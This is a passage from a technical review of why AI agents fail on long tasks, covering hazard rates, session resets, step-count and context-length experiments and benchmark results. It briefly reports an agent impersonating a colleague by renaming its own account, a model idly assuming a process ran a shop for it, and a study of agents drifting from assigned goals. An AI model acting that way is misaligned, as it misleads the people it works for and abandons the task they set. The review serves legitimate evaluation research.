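|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 (rising) | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| k = 1 (constant) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| k = 0.6 (falling) | 50% | 40% | 30% |

When the hazard falls with time, a reset does harm even if no information is lost, because it sends the agent back to the start of a session, when the risk is highest.

Real handovers are imperfect. Suppose each one keeps everything the next session needs with probability q, and the task fails otherwise. With k = 2, two sessions succeed with probability 0.71 × q, so they do no better than one session once q falls to about 0.71. Longer tasks may justify several resets, but each reset adds another handover, so a limit can be too short even for an agent that gets worse as it runs. If q is 95% in this example, the success rate peaks at 72% with four sessions. It falls to 59% with ten sessions,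 and with 14 or more it is below the 50% that the agent would achieve with no reset.

Reliability engineers know this trade-off as age replacement, the policy of replacing a part when it fails or reaches a set age, whichever comes first. A classical result is that early replacement is worthwhile only if the failure rate rises with age and a planned replacement costs less than a failure. Software rejuvenation depends on the same two conditions. For an agent, most of the loss from a reset is information that doesn't survive the handover, so better notes make more frequent resets worthwhile.

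The example also assumes that the risk depends on how long the session has lasted, but it may depend on where the agent is in the task. If a job ends with a difficult database migration, agents will fail more often towards the end, and the survival curve will show a rising hazard. A fresh agent would face the same migration, so a reset beforehand would not help. Similarly, if most failures happen early because agents misread the instructions, a second session that inherits a correct plan may avoid that risk. To separate the effect of the session from that of the task, an experimenter would have to give the same work to fresh and long-running agents.

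### Evidence for a falling hazard

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. According to Ord, k hardly changed as models improved. The newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout, not because it fell faster.

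If this pattern holds within each task, it is an argument against regular resets. It also lowers the estimate of how long a task an agent can complete very reliably. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is 37 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under a constant hazard. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain, so a company that needs its agent to succeed 99% of the time can't read a safe task length off METR's curves.

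Ord had raised another explanation for the falling hazard in a 2025 footnote, which is that some tasks may be harder than others that take a person just as long. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. An agent would then succeed on 74.5% of one-hour tasks, 61.5% of two-hour tasks and 54.8% of three-hour tasks. Read as a single survival curve, these figures give a hazard of 25.5% in the first hour, 17.4% in the second and 11.0% in the third. The hazard is constant within each task, but the calculated hazard falls because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, so its successes on longer tasks are mostly on easy ones.

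METR's data contain differences of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### What repeated runs can show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that horizon curves cannot settle whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises during a task. METR's curve has the form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. In Zhao's model, all tasks share one Weibull shape k but differ in difficulty. If the difficulties vary in the right way, any k of at least β can produce exactly the same curve. For example, a curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls slightly (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). In a simulation where every task had a constant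 hazard, the usual Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which would have looked like strong evidence of a falling hazard.

Measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish between the three explanations, since they all predict the same curve. However, a β above 1 would rule out a constant or falling hazard within this model. The estimates for o3 and GPT-5 were slightly above 1 in METR's first data release but below 1 in its second.

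Zhao's solution is to look at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p², the same as one run with twice the total risk. Making the task longer can also double the risk. The task has to be twice as long if the hazard is constant, 1.4 times as long if k = 2, because the risk then builds up faster, and 3.2 times as long if k = 0.6. In general the factor is 2^(1/k). One can therefore estimate k by finding how much longer a task has to be for the success rate of one run to fall to the rate at which two runs both succeed at the original length.

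As a rough example, if GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third of tasks, one run succeeds on 50% of all tasks and two runs both succeed on about 42%. On Zhao's fitted curve for GPT-5, a single run's success rate falls from 50% to 42% when the task is about 1.5 times as long. Because this factor is less than two, it suggests a rising hazard. Zhao's full analysis of METR's second release gives a factor of about 1.4.

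But runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the agent's hazard, such as a server fault that spoils every run started in the same hour. Zhao therefore also grouped runs into batches by start time and compared only runs from different batches. The analysis covers "frontier" models, meaning those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and counts a model as showing a rising hazard if the whole 95% interval for 1/k is below 1.

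| Runs compared | Rising hazard, first METR release | Rising hazard, second METR release |
|---|---|---|
| Different batches only | 5 of 5 models | 3 of 5 models |
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row is the most important qualification. When Zhao left out the tasks whose human times were estimates, none of the ten models in the second release showed a clear rise in hazard. Their intervals include 1, so their hazard could have been rising, constant or falling. But the finding of a rise depends on how METR obtained the human times, and Zhao could not establish why. Random error in those times would usually make a rise harder to detect, so it doesn't obviously explain a false one. A different mix of tasks at different lengths could bias the result either way.

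The comparison between batches is limited too, because it needs tasks with runs in at least two batches. In the second release, only five of the ten frontier models had enough such tasks. The comparison also can't remove a fault that affects every batch. Zhao tested for extra agreement within batches and found none overall, but in simulations the test usually missed a modest amount. The method assumes that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones, and that METR's type of curve is the right one for single runs. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and different software for the second release, but the two releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication. Both releases predate the models with week-long horizons.

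None of Zhao's main analyses found a model with a clearly falling hazard. The intervals were often wide, so this is weak evidence that the hazard doesn't fall, but it removes much of the support for the view that agents become safer the longer they run. The results for the frontier models don't depend on assuming a Weibull curve. A weaker assumption about how risk builds up is enough to reject the idea that the average hazard never rises, though it could still rise over some lengths and fall over others.

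Even a clear result would depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first hour of a task that takes a person two hours carries the same risks as a one-hour task. METR's data can't test this because they never include the same task at two lengths. A two-hour task may be a different kind of problem, with a harder idea in it from the start. If the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time people need for them, the method will find a k above 1 even if no agent gets worse during a session. A reset halfway through would then not make the task easier.

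Zhao therefore proposes experiments that stop the same task at several points and run each version repeatedly. Experimenters could also insert an error to see whether the agent recovers or makes further mistakes because of it.

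## Experiments that vary the number of steps

Several research groups have run simpler experiments that lengthen a task while keeping its individual steps about equally hard. If a model does worse at step 100 than at step 1, the decline is not due to harder steps.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the right answers to "apple", "chair", "apple" are 12, −18 and −6.

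The experiment used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The models were told to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

Compounding alone could explain that result, since a model that gets 95.5% of turns right has a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. So Sinha and colleagues also measured how often a model correctly added the latest number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This figure would stay level if the risk of error were constant, but it fell as the task went on.

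### Self-conditioning

The fall had two likely causes. A longer context might make the model less accurate whatever the context contains, or the model's own mistakes in the context might lead to more mistakes. To separate these causes, the experimenters replaced the model's real answers with artificial histories in which the earlier answers were either all correct or wrong in a chosen share of cases. They then compared accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so only the errors could account for a difference in accuracy.

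Both explanations were partly right. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, because a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

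The larger models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have several hundred billion parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but still got worse as the experimenters added errors to it.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. At turn 100, they were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One possible reason is that their training rewarded them for completing tasks. Another is that their context did not include their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reasoned about each turn afresh.

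Sinha and colleagues also gave reasoning models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list whose values each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. All these models date from 2025, so the totals are out of date, but the differences between models still matter. On this task, a cap of 400 steps would have suited Claude 4 Sonnet, restricted GPT-5 unnecessarily and been far too high for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding 2,176 numbers in one answer is easier than making 2,176 tool calls, because no new information arrives along the way and the numbers can be added in any order.

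It is less clear how often self-conditioning affects agents in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results.

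Errors can also cluster when models reason. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that steps in reasoning traces were wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. But, as with METR's data, a mix of easy and hard problems could produce the same pattern. Ruling this out requires an experiment that changes the earlier steps while keeping the problem the same.

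### Separating steps from context length

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* measured how quickly success fell as the number of operations grew from 2 to 32. The study analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four tasks. It ran three of these tasks (the account-balance task, following a variable through many assignments, and editing a string) in the versions listed below.

| How the operations arrive | Slope for each doubling of steps | Change in the odds of success |
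|---|---|---|
| One per turn, full history kept (natural) | −0.44 | down 36% |
| One per turn, history trimmed (compressed) | −0.69 | down 50% |
| All in one turn (padded) | −0.40 | down 33% |

The odds are the number of successes for each failure, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of four to one. Doubling the steps would lower its success rate to about 72% with the full history and 67% with a trimmed one.

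Success fell at about the same rate whether the operations came one at a time or all at once, so taking many turns was not the main problem. Shortening the context made the decline steeper, and the study concludes from this that step count matters and context length does not. This second conclusion is weaker, because trimming the history also removed some of the agent's own earlier work, and the loss of useful information could explain the steeper decline. The experiment also could not show what happens at several hundred thousand tokens, because 32 short operations would not fill much of a modern context window.

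Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result when they kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma3-12B. The model kept its total correct for longer when the history was shorter. In their task, the model needs only the latest total from its history, so trimming removes old errors without removing anything useful. An agent's history usually contains both errors and useful information, so the effect of trimming it depends on what the harness keeps.

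The fourth task, ToolQA, is the closest to real agent work. The agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and inspects each one to learn where to go next. When the chain had two steps, seven of the nine models always succeeded (the study's text says eight were at or near 100%, but its table shows seven). At 16 steps, no model succeeded more than 33% of the time.

For some models, success fell much more sharply than compounding predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of eight-step runs. With a constant risk of failure per step, it would succeed in about 76% of 16-step runs, but it succeeded in 13%. Each figure seems to come from only about 15 runs, since all are close to multiples of one fifteenth.

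These results are weak evidence about current agents. The three proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap even when new, and all the tasks were synthetic. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, as self-conditioning would predict, but the scoring could also explain the fall. An account balance that is wrong once stays wrong, so if the scoring compares each balance with the true one, a single early mistake can make every later step count as an error.

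The study's forecasts for longer tasks are also unusable. It projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 61% per step, but its own formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

### Which ability fails first

An agent does several things at once during a long task, and some may deteriorate sooner than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on 20 ledgers of 400 records each and scored three of these things separately. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. It also had to flag any code that had appeared before.

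The model never lost count in 8,000 steps. Its error rate in copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4% per step, although the data don't exclude a modest rise. When spotting duplicates, however, its hazard rate rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

The task became harder as the ledger grew, so even this rise in errors doesn't show that taking more steps made the model less accurate. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Most of the late errors were of two other kinds. The model missed some duplicates of codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which can't occur near the start of a ledger. It also flagged 39 new codes as duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first, perhaps because it had many more codes to confuse them with. A fresh model checking the same long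 list might have struggled too.

The counter was easy to disrupt. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, while its arithmetic hardly changed. A list of the codes seen so far helped it spot duplicates but also made it lose count in every run. In another test, Serval raised one of the model's past counts by 10, and the model carried the mistake forward in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the exact count before every record, it returned to the right number within two steps.

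The reminder also prevented errors when the irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. A single reminder after the first error was less dependable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. A harness could likewise repeat important facts at every step if it has a reliable source for them, such as a database query.

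Serval tested a small model on an artificial task, and adding one to a counter is easier than the running sum that Qwen3-32B failed to compute. Larger Qwen3 models also made far fewer duplicate errors. Late in the ledger, the 14-billion-parameter version had about an eighth of the smaller model's hazard rate.

Pai and Xian (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code derived from a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit ruined the result. With one hosting provider, the model was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, or 62%. Another 71 runs gave no answer, including some that Pai and Xian aborted during development, and counting them as failures lowers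 the success rate to 20%. Over 196 steps, a 62% success rate requires getting 99.76% of steps right, and a 20% rate requires 99.18%.

The same model did much worse when the harness didn't return its earlier reasoning with each call. Moving the same text into its visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 steps. But in the running-sum experiments, removing earlier reasoning didn't hurt the models and may have protected them. A step limit measured with one harness may therefore be wrong for the same model in another.

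### Late-2026 models on deeper tasks

An agent's step count can be a poor guide to how demanding its work is. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, distinguish the work in a task, which is the number of operations it needs, from its depth. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Renaming 400 functions may be a lot of work with little depth, because one script could do most of it.

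Huang and colleagues estimate a task's depth as the smallest number of turns in which an agent can solve it. They tell the agent its turn limit and stop it when it reaches that limit. They found that 94% of the solved tasks from four automatically generated benchmarks needed no more than three turns, though agents usually took more without a limit. On two benchmarks written or reviewed by people, other models did worse on deeper tasks, even after adjustment for the amount of work. The number of turns an agent happened to take did not help predict difficulty once depth was known.

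They then built 105 much deeper tasks, most with six segments. In these tasks, the agent changes real software, and each segment depends on earlier ones. A run ended at the first segment the agent failed.

| Model | Runs passed | Turns per run | Minutes per run | Tokens in context at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 36 | 10 | 40,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32 | 6 | 29,000 |
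| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 48 | 40 | 50,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 26 | 25 | 37,000 |

Every model failed more than half its runs, typically within an hour and long before the context reached 150,000 tokens. A two-hour limit or a typical compaction threshold would have prevented few of these failures. The length of a run in minutes is also a poor indicator of reliability, since GPT-6.1 Sol was both the fastest model in the table and one of the two best.

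Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each segment it reached about 88% of the time on average, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. The gap widened over six segments, with Sonnet passing all six 47% of the time and GLM 16%. A constant risk of failure per segment would give almost the same figures, so there is no sign here that the agents got worse as they worked or that resets would help.

The task length at which agents start to fail also varies with the kind of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. A robot agent might reliably move one block but fail completely at three moves in a row, while web agents could handle a similar number of steps. A single step limit for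 all of an agent's duties would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

The software around a model can change how much length affects its performance, even in the newest systems. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The longer chains were different tasks, so some of the decline may be due to difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra faced the same tasks with and without Codex CLI.

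Performance does not decline on some long tasks. *StoreBench* (2026) has agents run a simulated online shop, with up to twelve operations a day. Six of seven models scored higher over a full year than on the short tasks, and Claude Fable 5 went from 0.63 to 0.97. This shows that agents can still do well over thousands of steps when they can start each day by checking the actual state of the shop. It doesn't show that longer runs make agents better, because the year-long version used a different harness and had no scripted shocks. The exception, Gemini 3.8 Flash, assumed in four of its nine attempts that a background process was running the shop and waited, an error that time alone would never have corrected.

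### Clock time and unchecked steps

The most direct test of clock time favours longer runs. *Infrathon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks to speed up AI software. It compared using each model's hours for one long run with splitting them between two or four shorter runs and keeping the best result. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all six for GPT-6 Astra and three of six for Claude Opus 5.5. Each short run started from nothing, so the experiment doesn't test a reset with good notes. Even so, a general cap on hours per run would have made most of these results worse.

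A limit set late in a run would also miss many failures because the mistake comes early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median first fault appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate a hazard rate, but it suggests an independent reviewer would often have had enough evidence to step in.

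In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Checking who had received the message would have exposed the problem.

Asking the agent to check its own work is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their total at each turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

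A check also has to cover more than the conversation. In the running sum, the total exists only in the text, so correcting the history corrects the error. But an agent may already have written the wrong value to a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents just after such a mistake and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured the share of the next few entries in a plan that ended up correct. A note that truthfully described the error raised this share to 66%, from 51% with a neutral note. When they instead rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in place, the share fell from 50% to 44%. Before a harness resets an agent or tidies its history, it should therefore check what the agent has changed, and it should report any damage it can't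 undo to the next session.

Checking every step can make the number of steps almost irrelevant. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrated this with Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. A separate agent handled each move, and the system chose among several answers by vote, discarding responses that showed signs of trouble. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Few jobs suit this method, because each agent needs a complete description of the current state in a short prompt, and voting helps only if the models don't tend to make the same mistake.

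These experiments support capping an operating envelope by dependent steps since the last check more strongly than by clock time. The cap should be based on measured reliability. If an agent gets 99.76% of steps right, as the better reading of the MD5 results implies, it can take about 43 dependent steps before the chance of an error passes 10%. At 99.18%, it can take only 12. An agent that can notice and fix its own mistakes could safely go further.

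The benefit also depends on whether the agent can fix what a check finds. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 could retry each failed segment once from a clean starting point, with the same 88% chance of success, its success rate over six segments would rise from 46% to about 92%. GLM-5.3-Flash, at 74% per segment, would go from 16% to about 66%. These figures are optimistic because they assume a perfect check and a second attempt that doesn't repeat the first mistake. No model ever succeeded on 29 of the 90 tasks that all six attempted, so a retry on those tasks would probably have failed too.

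## Experiments that vary how full the context is

Most experiments on step count used short contexts, so they are a poor guide to how an agent behaves after reading several hundred thousand tokens. Other researchers have kept the task the same and varied the amount of text around it. A fuller context might make an agent less accurate, or it might make the agent less likely to follow a goal or rule that is still in its context. These are separate problems, because an agent can state its goal correctly and still act against it.

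### Lost in the middle and context rot

An influential early experiment, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or end of the stack and worst when it was in the middle. Developers also began using a simpler test called the needle in a haystack, in which the model has to find one sentence in a long, unrelated text. By 2025, leading models had nearly perfect scores on it.

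Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) made the needle test harder and ran it on 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one version, the model had to say what writing advice the user had received from a college classmate, and the needle was a sentence recommending writing every week. The text could also contain distractors, such as a sentence in which a college professor recommended writing every day. Chroma tried eight input lengths and put the needle in 11 positions.

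Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question's wording was less similar to the needle's. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. When distractors were present, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which an agent's user would find harder to notice. The needle's position made no notable difference, so the weakness in the middle of the context did not reappear in this test.

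Chroma also asked models 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. It gave them either the whole history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging about 300. Every model did better with the short version. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the history did not give the dates.

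Chroma sells search technology that helps developers put less text into the context, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also doesn't isolate length, because a model given the whole history has to find the relevant parts as well as use them.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a model's ability to find information in a long input separately from its ability to use it. They inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short mathematics, coding and general-knowledge problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

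Even blank space caused errors. One problem stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asked for x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

The largest losses were mostly in two small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Gemini model four kinds of task with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space. With the full 30,000, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task lost no more than seven points, and one of those improved by six. The exception was Claude 3.5 on general knowledge, which lost 68 points. Claude 3.5's results for two other tasks are identical at every length, so one set may be a copying error. Length alone can therefore do harm, but most of the larger models lost little at 30,000 tokens.

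### Three proposed causes

One explanation is that tokens share a fixed amount of the model's attention. Each new token the model writes depends on a weighted mix of the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to one. The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse* reports a similar explanation from Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, who advised removing irrelevant material so the model can concentrate on what matters.

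In a simplified example of this competition, one relevant token has a score of s and each of N irrelevant tokens has a score of 0. The standard formula then gives the relevant token a weight of e^s / (e^s + N).

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token, s = 10 | s = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 77% |

Real models combine many such calculations, so these don't predict accuracy. But they illustrate why a model that separates relevant from irrelevant text more sharply can handle a much longer context. Competition for attention doesn't imply one fixed limit for every model.

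A second cause is distractors, text that resembles the right answer and so may score nearly as high as the needle. A longer context has room for more of them, and an agent produces many as it works. After ten edits to a file, the context may contain ten versions of the same function, nine of them out of date. These 50,000 tokens of old drafts could do more harm than the same amount of unrelated log entries.

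The third proposed cause is position, including how far the model has to look back. Du and colleagues found evidence that distance matters even without competition from irrelevant tokens. When they blocked the model from attending to those tokens, so that it could see only the facts and the question, its performance fell by a similar amount. The remaining difference from the short problem was the gap between the facts and the question. But performance also fell when the facts came immediately before the question, so a failure to look back far enough doesn't fully explain the effect. Chroma doesn't explain the mechanism, and no single cause fits all of these results.

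Du and colleagues found a partial remedy. They had the model copy the relevant facts out of the long text, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only those facts and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results on a standard long-context test by up to 4%. A harness could do something similar before an important decision, but only when the model can identify which facts it will need.

### Scores up to a million tokens

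Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) is a common test for current models. The model is given a long artificial conversation containing several near-identical requests and must reproduce the answer to a particular one. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of returning the second poem about tapirs. The eight-needle version has eight such requests, so the other seven answers act as distractors.

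OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 100.0% for inputs between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for inputs between 512,000 and one million. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

Earlier models from 2026 did much worse near a million tokens. The table combines OpenAI's figures with scores collected in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* and CodingFleet's *Context window lie*.

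| Model | Eight-needle score at or near one million tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |

Newer models sometimes do worse. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6, and CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. A context limit measured on Opus 4.6 would therefore not have suited Opus 4.7.

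A high needle score also doesn't mean that a model can use everything in its context. Suppose an agent has read 400,000 tokens of customer correspondence. To answer "What delivery address did customer 212 give in March?", it needs to find one message. To answer "Which customers changed their address after placing an order but before we shipped it?", it has to find three dates for every customer and compare them. Errors compound across facts as they do across steps. If the agent retrieves each fact correctly 99% of the time, it has a 99% chance of answering the first question correctly. If the second answer depends on 60 facts, the chance falls to about 55%.

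GraphWalks, a test in which the context describes a large network of connected points, shows a similar gap. In the "parents" task, the model lists the points that lead directly to a given point. In the search task, it starts from one point and follows the connections outwards over several steps. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the parents task at one million tokens but 79.4 on the search task. Its search score at 256,000 tokens was 91.1. Claude Opus 4.8's search score fell from 85.9 at 256,000 tokens to 68.1 at one million.

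Part of this decline comes from the task itself. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, which is harder to search. A reset would remove only the part of the decline caused by the crowded context.

A longer context can hurt agents' performance much more than text-retrieval scores suggest. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context, but they mostly failed because they lost track of the objective or repeated unproductive actions. Those agents predate the models with near-perfect needle scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, but this is the developer's own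 description and covers work spread over more than one context window.

### Why "percent full" is misleading

Many harnesses display context fill as a percentage, which is useful for knowing when space will run out but much less useful for predicting errors. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in an experiment with four models. The experiment used AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which an agent has to call several tools in the right order. Some tasks are harmful, such as committing fraud, and others are harmless equivalents. The researchers chose the easiest versions, which have step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding (800,000 in one case). The table shows results on the harmless tasks with random padding placed after the instructions.

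| Model | Context window | Share filled by 100,000 tokens | Effect of padding on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 2,000,000 | 5% | sharp fall between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens; zero at 200,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1,000,000 | 10% | from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 25% | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tried |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | 78% | down about 10 points at the longest padding |

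(Hadeliya and colleagues give DeepSeek's longest padding as 200,000 tokens, which is more than the window they list for it, so the exact length is uncertain.)

Grok 4 Fast had the largest window and the worst result. It completed nothing at 200,000 tokens, but a rule that agents must stop when their context window is 50% full would have let it continue to one million. The same rule would have stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, which held up better, at 64,000. A percentage can mislead even when windows are the same size. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have windows of one million tokens, but their needle scores near that length were 74%, 32% and 26%.

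A given percentage also represents more text when a developer enlarges the window. If the window grows from 200,000 tokens to a million, half of it grows from 100,000 tokens to 500,000. A company that kept its 50% rule after such an upgrade would allow five times as much text without any new evidence that the agent could handle it.

The type and placement of the padding mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano did worst when the padding was other task descriptions and best when it was unrelated fiction. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the instructions. An agent that receives its instructions at the start and then accumulates hours of tool output has the less favourable order, but a harness can help by repeating the instructions near the end of the context.

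### Goals beyond 100,000 tokens

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its given goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund in *Technical Report*. The system prompt, a set of general instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent traded shares each quarter. No share offered both low emissions and high profits, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

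The main score is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in suitable companies in a baseline run without pressure, minus the share it invests in them in the test. If an agent invests 80% of the budget suitably in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent fails to sell holdings that conflict with its goal.

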